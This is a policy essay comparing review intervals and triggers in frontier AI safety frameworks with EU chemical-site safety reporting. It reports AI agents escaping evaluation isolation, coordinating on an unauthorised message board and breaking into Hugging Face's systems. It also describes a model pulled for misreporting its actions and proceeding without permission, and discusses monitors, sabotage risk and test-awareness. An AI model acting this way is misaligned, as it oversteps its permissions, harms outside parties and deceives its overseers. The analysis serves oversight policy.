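A developer can use the same formula to choose a review interval. If it thinks its safeguards can cope with a fourfold increase, it can wait for two doublings, which take 8 months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one. A five-year interval would be short enough only if the doubling time were at least two and a half years.

Deciding how much growth is tolerable is harder than the arithmetic. Anthropic included a sixfold safety margin for further scaling in an early version of its policy, but acknowledged in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin. It could not confidently predict such margins with its methods, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

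### Hazards that developers are still defining

AI developers are still deciding which hazards their frameworks should cover and how to recognise them, whereas fuel depot operators already know that petrol burns. Even the unexpected explosion at Buncefield involved this familiar substance.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, added a set of thresholds below its *critical capability levels*, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm without further safeguards. The lower thresholds cover risks that are significant but not severe. The framework also moved misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, out of an exploratory section and added a procedure for deciding when that risk is acceptable. With a five-year interval and no earlier revision, Google DeepMind would have used its 2024 framework until 2029 without either change.

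Developers can also drop a hazard from their safety plans. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Google DeepMind still had a critical capability level for harmful manipulation a year later. A chemical operator cannot do this, because the Directive lists the substances and quantities that bring a site under the rules.

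An agreed threshold can become harder to apply as models improve, and a review every five years could come too late to help. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, although the threshold did not require one.

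### Three years of revisions

The largest developers have revised their frameworks much more often than every five years.

| Developer | Versions of the framework | Time between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nine, from 19 September 2023 to 8 July 2026 | 27 days to about 13 months |
| Google DeepMind | Four, from 17 May 2024 to 17 April 2026 | About 7 to 9 months |
| OpenAI | Two, on 18 December 2023 and 15 April 2025 | About 16 months |

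If Anthropic had followed a five-year rule and nothing had triggered an earlier review, its first review would be due in September 2028.

Some revisions changed very little, so counting versions overstates the pace of change. Four of Anthropic's nine versions took effect between April and July 2026, and the company described the first of these as a minor update. Its main versions were further apart, with 2.0 coming about 13 months after 1.0, and 3.0 about 16 months after 2.0. Google DeepMind has revised its framework more regularly, and the gaps have shortened slightly, from nearly nine months to about seven.

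OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework as a "living document", much like the living safety report that the British authority hoped for. It published the second version 16 months later, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and announced in August 2026, after another 16 months, that it would revise the framework again. By then, its models were reaching or approaching thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

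OpenAI may still have done the yearly review it had promised and found nothing to change. In May 2026 it published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it described as an explanation of how its practices match new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). So its written commitments did change, although the main framework stayed the same.

### Would good triggers make the interval unimportant?

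One argument for long intervals is that they do no harm if the triggers work. A developer that reviews its plan before every important change and after every incident should find nothing new at the periodic review. This argument is close to Beals's idea of the five-year review as a backstop, and it is correct but incomplete.

In Britain, however, the triggers did not work well enough. By 2004 HSE had received far fewer revised safety reports than it expected, and five years later Stoker thought most companies still waited for the deadline. These operators had a legal duty, a regulator and often decades of experience with their hazards. AI developers are unlikely to do better with triggers they have only recently started using.

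AI developers also change their products more often, so the same rate of mistakes would leave more changes unexamined. Suppose a chemical site makes one significant change a year and its operator recognises nine out of ten. Over five years, the expected number of missed changes is

1 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

An AI developer that makes ten significant changes a year and is just as careful would miss

10 × 0.1 × 5 = 5

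To get back to 0.5, the developer would have to either review its plan every six months or keep the five-year interval and recognise 99% of its significant changes. The numbers are invented, but the argument does not depend on any prediction about AI progress.

Events at OpenAI in summer 2026 give some support to both sides. Its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it had early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. Without waiting for a yearly deadline, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and announced that it would revise its framework.

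But OpenAI also acknowledged a gap in its earlier safeguards, which had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every case in which models used tools. A careful periodic review might have questioned that choice before anything went wrong. However, OpenAI had already promised yearly reviews, so a short interval does not guarantee that reviewers will question such a choice.

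### Hurried tests and moving standards

Reviewing more often can make each review worse. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late because its staff were improving their *elicitation*, the techniques for getting a model to show the most it can do. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

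The company made a similar change in July 2026. Its risk reports can now describe the situation on a fixed *coverage date* instead of the day of publication, so that staff do not have to rush to analyse last-minute changes. The report published on 14 August covers the period up to 15 July. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 19% in those 30 days. That delay seems acceptable for a more careful report, provided the developer deals separately with any serious change in the meantime.

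Anthropic's reasons are plausible, but it benefits from more time, and it set both deadlines itself. An outside authority would be better placed to judge whether a developer needs a longer interval or more staff.

Frequent revisions also make it harder to tell whether a model has become safer. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026 and changed its policy four times between them. Three of those updates clarified or revised a capability threshold. If a model stays below the AI research threshold in both reports, a reader has to check whether the threshold changed.

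A revision can weaken a standard as well as strengthen it. In May 2025 Anthropic reduced the range of attackers that one of its security standards covered. The earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but an outsider might reasonably disagree.

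These problems are a reason to separate reviewing a framework from revising it. A developer can check its framework often without rewriting it each time. When it changes a threshold, it could apply both the old and new thresholds to the same model in its next report. The French environment ministry has a similar aim when it requires chemical operators to keep the same names and numbers for accident scenarios.

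### Four months to examine a seven-week leader

HSE aims to examine a revised chemical safety report within four months. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the median time a model spends at the top of its capability index is about seven weeks. If a developer submitted a report on the leading model on 1 March and the authority replied on 1 July, two newer models might already have taken the lead, one in late April and another in early June.

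The comparison has limits, because the new leaders may come from other companies and people go on using a model after a better one appears. An examination could also reveal a weakness that the developer carried over into its next model. But an authority that took four months over every report would often finish too late to influence a release. Ireland's four-week limit for replying about a modification would be a better starting point.

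The AI Office should at least be able to read the reports. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217 pages, according to thezvi's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*. If 15 companies each sent two reports of that length a year, the office would receive about 6,500 pages. The experts behind the EU Code's safety chapter wanted a unit of 100 people, which could read that much.

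Checking whether the reports are right takes much longer. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its safety work. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is 24 person-months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.

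If examiners did the same for 15 companies twice a year, they would need 720 person-months a year, or 60 people working full time on this subject alone. They would have little time left to examine the risks of cyberattacks or biological weapons. An authority would probably have to check most updates briefly and choose a few for close examination, as HSE does when it samples safety measures on site. Shortening the interval without adding examiners would make each examination shallower.

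### Reviewing at each release

Reviewing a model report at each release avoids having to guess how fast AI will improve, because the number of reviews rises and falls with the number of releases.

Google DeepMind already works roughly like this. It carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, except for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it checks whether the model has meaningful new abilities or performs much better. Its framework requires another full assessment only if these improvements could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

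Google DeepMind also sets *alert thresholds* slightly below its critical levels, to warn staff that a model may reach one before the next full assessment. If progress is so fast that this margin becomes too small, the company can test more often or move the alert thresholds. Like the calculation above, this approach relates the interval to the speed of change, but the company doesn't commit to a particular margin.

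However, a review at release is too late for some risks. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so a review before its release could have come after the attack. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would bring the review forward to when the model is gaining new abilities.

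Reviews at release would also miss older models that a company no longer updates but people still use, so those models need review at a fixed interval.

### Different intervals for the framework and the model report

A framework and a model report go out of date for different reasons, so they need different review intervals. A model report may need correcting whenever the model changes, but if a developer changed its framework that often, it would be hard to hold the developer to its own standards.

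In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI already sets separate review schedules for the framework and for its model reports. It commits to assessing the framework at least every 12 months, and every six months it decides whether to update the reports for its most capable models. Between full assessments, it may also run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated version or has reason to think the risk has changed.

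An exception weakens the six-monthly commitment. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one. The EU Code's version of this exception also requires the model's tendencies and its available tools or resources to be unchanged. OpenAI could therefore skip the regular update for a model with the same capabilities but access to new tools, unless someone decided that the new tools had materially increased the risk.

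A better rule would require developers to review every model report still in use at least every six months, even if the model has not changed. If nothing important has happened, the review could be short. The developer would check for new ways around the safeguards, new uses and tools, incidents, and research that casts doubt on the earlier tests, then confirm the result in writing. The developer would still do a full reassessment before a new release or a major training run.

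One year seems about right for the framework. The main versions from Anthropic and OpenAI have come 13 to 16 months apart, so a yearly review would come slightly before the developers would otherwise make major changes. With a six-month interval, staff might have to start reviewing a version while they were still putting it into practice. With a two-year interval, time horizons would grow 64-fold between reviews at the faster rate and about elevenfold at the slower one.

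A yearly review, like the French "management by differences", can miss a hazard that the first version left out. Every second or third review could start with a new list of hazards, drawn up by people who did not write the existing framework. The developer would have to explain every difference between the new list and the old one.

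## Which changes and incidents should reopen a frontier AI plan

With a yearly review, a framework can go up to twelve months without being looked at, so the triggers for earlier review have to cover most of what changes in between. Seveso III has triggers for planned modifications, major accidents at the operator's own site, and new facts or knowledge. All three make sense for AI, but the modification trigger needs the most adapting, because a chemical operator can work out more of a change's effect before making it than an AI developer can.

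### Checking a model before it exists

The operator of a fuel depot can calculate how far a fire would reach from a tank that nobody has built yet. An AI developer can guess how capable its next model will be, but it can only measure this after at least some of the training, and by then the model may already be dangerous. A single review "in advance" is therefore not enough. The developer needs at least three checkpoints:

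- Before training, it can check whether its isolation and monitoring would hold against a model somewhat stronger than it expects, and decide which test results would make it stop.
- Before internal use, it can test the model itself and decide what staff may connect it to.
- Before release, it can add what staff have learned from using the model, and consider what strangers might do with it.

OpenAI now works in much the same way. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. METR's earlier *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically planned tests during training and before and after deployment.

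The later checkpoints have already led OpenAI to hold back models. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model for long tasks that a limited group of staff had begun to use. Their use revealed failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

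The checkpoint before training is the easiest to treat as a formality because there is no model to test yet. But it is the only checkpoint some models will reach. For example, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### No table of failure frequencies

An Irish chemical operator starts its risk estimate from standard failure frequencies, which exist because there are many similar tanks and some of them leak. Nobody has comparable frequencies for AI, because serious accidents are few and each new model differs from the ones that caused them.

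After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise computer infrastructure during a difficult cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. The rate is useful for comparing the two set-ups, but it can't be used to estimate how many accidents to expect in a year, because ordinary users rarely set tasks like these.

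More research does not always resolve uncertainty about a risk in time. Anthropic explained in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

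### More risk from the same model

A model can also become more dangerous without any further training. The developer might connect it to the internet, let it work for longer, run more copies at once, offer it to more people or switch off a safeguard. A trigger that applies only to new training would miss these changes.

Internal use is particularly easy to miss. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the models it has deployed externally, but covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that result from getting around oversight. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a trigger for internal models. It requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose a significantly greater risk of undermining human control in a high-stakes setting, or of automating research, than any model it has analysed publicly.

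Article 11 of Seveso III requires the review to come before the change. Anthropic's 30-day period, by contrast, starts when the company reaches its conclusion about a model, which staff may already be using. The next risk report must also discuss whether decisions to start using such models internally still look reasonable. That discussion is worthwhile, but it looks back at decisions already made, so it is more like an accident investigation than a modification review.

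### What developers have used instead

In place of "significant modification", frontier AI plans first used an increase in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements that get more out of it. OpenAI's December 2023 framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic used a fourfold increase. The October 2024 version of its policy also required an assessment after six months of accumulated post-training improvements.

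An advantage of this trigger is that a developer knows the number before it starts, but choosing the multiple is difficult. Another forum post, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, cited research in which learning from examples in a prompt, an important ability, emerged fully over a fivefold increase. A developer that tested at every doubling would have checked twice during that increase, and one that tested at every fourfold increase would have checked once. The post concluded that a threefold increase or less could conceivably change the risk. Even a very small multiple would miss a change of tools or safeguards.

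Anthropic has since replaced this trigger with its regular risk reports, plus a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Anthropic decides for itself what "significantly" means, and chemical operators have had the same problem interpreting the word for decades.

Capability thresholds are the other substitute. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reduced its capability levels to two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI decided it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused all Astra work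 that did not meet stricter security requirements, although the assessment was only preliminary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI was sensible to act on "cannot rule out", a standard similar to "could" in Article 11. If it had waited for a firm answer, the work would have continued for another three and a half weeks.

But Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, and it was not involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, so the models that were involved had not triggered this threshold. They were still able to break in under the test's conditions, which included fewer safeguards than usual and a way to share what they found. A threshold based only on ability does not account for those conditions.

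### A fictitious update in two stages

The Irish test for chemical sites starts with a quick check of the consequences, followed by a detailed estimate if anything looks worse. Suppose an AI company applies the same method to a coding assistant that a small group of customers is trying out. The company wants to give the assistant internet access, let it work alone for twelve hours instead of one, and sell it to everyone. It will not retrain the model, but it plans to add an automatic monitor that stops the assistant if it goes beyond its instructions.

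For the preliminary check, the company leaves the monitor out and asks whether an accident could reach further, affect more people, do more harm or become more likely. Until now, a mistake could damage only the customer's own code, but with internet access it could also damage the systems of companies that don't use the assistant. The update therefore fails the check, and the company doesn't need to estimate any probabilities to see this. If the update had only changed the menu layout, the company could have logged its reasons and gone ahead.

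This stage carries over almost unchanged, including the Irish rule that new safeguards do not count yet.

The detailed estimate is harder to make. The company gives each version of the assistant 4,000 test tasks that it cannot finish without exceeding its permissions. The current version exceeds them in 20 tasks (0.5%), and the new version does so in 100 (2.5%) because it keeps trying for longer. The company estimates from its records that one real task in 1,000 also cannot be finished within the assistant's permissions. In tests, the monitor stops 95% of the violations.

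| | Current version | Update without monitor | Update with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tasks with the temptation | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Violations a month | 0.1 | 25 | 25 |
| Violations not stopped | 0.1 | 25 | 1.25 |

Even with the monitor, the company should expect 12.5 times as many unstopped violations as before. Most of the increase comes from selling the assistant to more people. Engineers looking only at the model might not have counted that as a modification.

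The company can use these figures to choose safeguards. To keep unstopped violations at the present level, the monitor would have to catch 99.6% of all violations. Alternatively, the company could start with 80,000 tasks a month and expand as the monitor improves. As in Ireland, it should list the other safeguards it considered and justify each one it rejected.

An Irish operator would now calculate the annual risk of death. The AI company cannot, because it does not know how often an unstopped violation leads to serious harm. It expects 15 such violations a year, which would mean one accident in about 67 years if one in 1,000 does serious harm, or three accidents every two years if one in ten does. No accident record is good enough to choose between these figures.

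There is also no official limit to compare the answer with. Ireland's authority decided that a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 a year is generally low enough for a chemical site's neighbours, but nobody has set a similar figure for coding assistants. A coding assistant has no site boundary, so it isn't obvious whose risk to calculate.

The multiplication also treats each violation as a separate event. This is reasonable for most tanks, because a leak in one does not make leaks in others more likely. But the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion shared their discoveries with each other, so one success could make many others more likely, and the real number of violations could be far higher than the number in the table. It could also be higher if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

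Until there are better numbers, "no worse than in the last report" is probably the most practical limit, though it accepts whatever risk the company was already taking. The company should at least compare each update with the last version it assessed in full, so that small increases do not add up unnoticed.

### Eight weeks of warnings

The intrusion at Hugging Face is the best-documented case for testing the other triggers. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations with several *agents*, AI models that carry out tasks using software tools. It had removed some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on isolation from the internet to contain them. The dates below come from OpenAI's blog post and its longer technical report.

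| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training gain internet access they should not have. An internal team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that it need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident. |
| 7 July | After closing the routes it has found, OpenAI resumes the evaluations. |
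| 8 July | Agents find another way to the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face and starts to contain it. |

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It later updated its first statement (OpenAI, 2026) to announce that METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, would independently assess the models' behaviour. Both reports came out on 26 August.

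Many of the agents were stuck on test problems that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some looked for answers on other companies' systems. They exchanged messages on an improvised board that OpenAI had not authorised. Some agents refused to take part, and others recognised that they were probably going beyond their task but continued.

A team had seen signs of the message board in May, and the staff who responded to the June alarm also found it. Yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage and decided on the restart did not know the board existed or why it mattered.

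Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Outsiders cannot say much more about why it did not. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore leaves out what the team saw in May and the decision in June to let the evaluation continue.

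### The trigger that came first

An accident trigger like Seveso's would have applied after the break-in of 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI could not have acted on it before 20 July, when it made the connection. Nobody was hurt, so the Directive's exact wording might not have covered the incident. An AI rule would need its own definition of a major accident, which should probably include a break-in to another company's working systems.

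The knowledge trigger would have applied much earlier, around 26 May. OpenAI was relying on isolation, and a team had just seen that isolation fail. As far as anyone knew, nothing outside had suffered serious damage, so the chemical industry would call this a near miss. Reviewers would have had to consider whether the company could safely give its next models harder cybersecurity tasks behind the same barrier. The break-in began 46 days after the team saw the failure. The June alarm, two weeks before the break-in, was another new fact.

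The restart on 7 July could also count as a modification, because OpenAI had repaired an important safeguard in two days and was about to rely on it again. It had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found another the next day. The Flixborough inquiry thought the company should have inspected its other five reactors before restarting. The equivalent for OpenAI would have been to ask what else agents with this behaviour might try.

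A developer owes a model report when it puts a model on the market, but the main model in this case was an internal prototype. If the trigger had applied only to model reports, OpenAI might have had no report to reopen. Developers therefore need a trigger that reopens either the framework or a separate safety document for the research environment when a barrier around internal work fails.

No one can know whether a review in May would have prevented the intrusion, but OpenAI's later tests suggest it would have had a good chance if it had led to better monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company replayed the recorded activity through its new system, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This evidence is encouraging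 but not independent, because OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it had already studied in detail and used to improve its monitors.

An alert is also only useful if somebody stops the run. In June there was an alert, people investigated it, and the evaluation continued.

### From the pause to new rules

After discovering the intrusion, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided which kinds of work could resume. On 18 August, four weeks after the disclosure, it announced the wider pause in reinforcement learning and new monitoring rules.

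All training and evaluation that uses tools now needs monitoring if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that applied in June. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

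The rules were soon tested. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached the internet. The new system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began to examine it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The response was far quicker than in May or June, but isolation had failed again, two months after the company began to strengthen it. By November OpenAI considered it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, and it had built a control that can stop a research workload within 35 seconds.

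OpenAI has taken longer to revise its framework than to repair the safeguards. It promised a revision in August but apparently had not published one by late November. It was right to repair the safeguards first, just as a fuel depot with two broken switches should fix them before revising its safety report. But four months after the disclosure, outsiders were still comparing OpenAI's conduct with a framework that the company considers too narrow. Seveso III allows a similar delay, because it sets no deadline for finishing a review after an accident.

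A developer needs to respond to an incident at different speeds. It has minutes to stop a dangerous run, and perhaps a few days to decide whether the failed barrier is good enough for a restart. A review of the whole framework can reasonably take several weeks, but the developer should set a date for it as soon as the incident happens. If these steps share one procedure, an emergency stop may have to wait for a committee, or a quick repair may be mistaken for a full review.

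The intrusion also gave other companies a reason to check their own systems. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, Free Press Journal reported. The knowledge trigger is meant to prompt this kind of check. Making the check compulsory would be safer, because a company that does not check its systems will not find breaches to disclose.

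### Safety cases that change with the system

A developer could make triggers more reliable by connecting each one to the claim it would disprove. It could do this in a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A Seveso safety report has a similar purpose. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and that safety cases are one way to do so. It also said they could be useful in decisions about internal deployment.

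An ordinary safety case describes an AI system as it was when the case was written. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues adapted an idea from work on self-driving vehicles and proposed a partly automated system for keeping the case up to date. The developer links its safety claims to measurable indicators, and when an indicator moves outside its limit, the updating system shows which parts of the argument may no longer hold.

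Suppose a developer claims that its cybersecurity evaluations cannot harm anyone outside the company. One supporting claim is that agents cannot reach the internet, and its indicator is the number of outside connections, which should be zero. If there is even one, the system marks the supporting claim as unproven, along with every conclusion that depends on it. Staff would then have to repair the barrier, find another safeguard or stop the evaluations. In OpenAI's case, an indicator like this could have linked what one team saw in May to the decision others made in July.

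The method is a more complete version of the conditions that the EU Code asks developers to list in their model reports. Beals saw new risk assessments in Britain that never reached the safety report, and the method could also help with that problem.

An indicator, however, can only monitor a claim that somebody thought to make. If the original argument leaves out the possibility that agents will cooperate, no indicator will track messages between them. People can also dismiss a warning, or raise the threshold because it keeps being exceeded. If the document changes every day, an outside examiner needs a dated copy to assess. Continuous updating would still take some of the effort that Beals warned about, since people have to decide what each warning means.

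Automation creates a further difficulty when AI models do some of the checking. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of proof if AI systems come to do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A safety case that updates itself would need the same caution.

There is still no settled way to write these arguments. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues still called the debate on frontier AI safety cases "nascent" and wanted to rethink its foundations. OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in training on 29 September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* quotes the company as treating safety cases as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI thought it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.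 The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

The proposals do contain some good ideas for triggers. Developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this would block further progress. They should keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and an urgent alert should be able to pause a run automatically. thezvi thought that fully implementing the proposals would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but did not know whether it would be enough.

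By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had already introduced. Its own staff carry out the review between stages, and its Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the conclusions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. By contrast, a chemical operator has to convince a public authority with its safety argument.

### Revisions that loosen a plan

A review can also weaken a plan, and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy is the clearest example so far. Under the original policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The safeguards it considers necessary for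 the most dangerous abilities are now largely in the second group, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. If there is strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies if the competitors are close and careless, although this may be when a pause is hardest and most needed. In April the company added that it might pause in other circumstances, without committing itself to do so.

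Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, so reaching one did not persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the later safeguards to be easy to achieve, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

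The main argument is that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. This argument is serious, and openly dropping a promise is better than quietly failing to keep it. But any company can make the same argument, and each decides for itself whether its competitors are careful enough.

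*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic author, argues that the old commitment was never as firm as it looked, because the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also confirms that outsiders should not have relied on the commitment.

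Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a list of the differences, by the day it takes effect. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. But the reviewer does not judge the outcomes, and the check no longer covers a commitment once the company has removed it.

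Readers also have to decide whether a revision loosens anything. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified its threshold for automating AI research, which partly depends on how much AI progress speeds up. The company would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slowed it so that the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. That may be the better definition, but it excludes a case that some readers of the old text would have included. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, it said it would handle the risk through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. Those policies might protect people as well as the framework did, but someone who read only the framework could not tell.

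One remedy is to treat weakening a commitment like a significant modification. Before the change takes effect, the developer would explain what it is removing, why, and what will control the risk instead, and someone outside the company would review the explanation. Anthropic already tries not to lower a target on its list of safety goals just because it hasn't met that target. The same principle could apply to the whole policy, and an outsider could judge whether the company has followed it.

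A chemical operator can loosen its documents as well. After a review, the operator of a fuel depot might decide that it no longer needs a planned sprinkler system and delete it from the safety report. But the directive still requires the new report to demonstrate that the operator has taken the necessary measures. An inspector can disagree that it has, and the authority must prohibit operation if the measures are seriously deficient. The operator could not justify the deletion by showing that a competitor in another country also lacks sprinklers.

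The common standard also weakens the argument from competition, because the rivals of an operator that pays for better protection have the same legal duty. Anthropic comes to a similar conclusion about AI. It says in its policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough.
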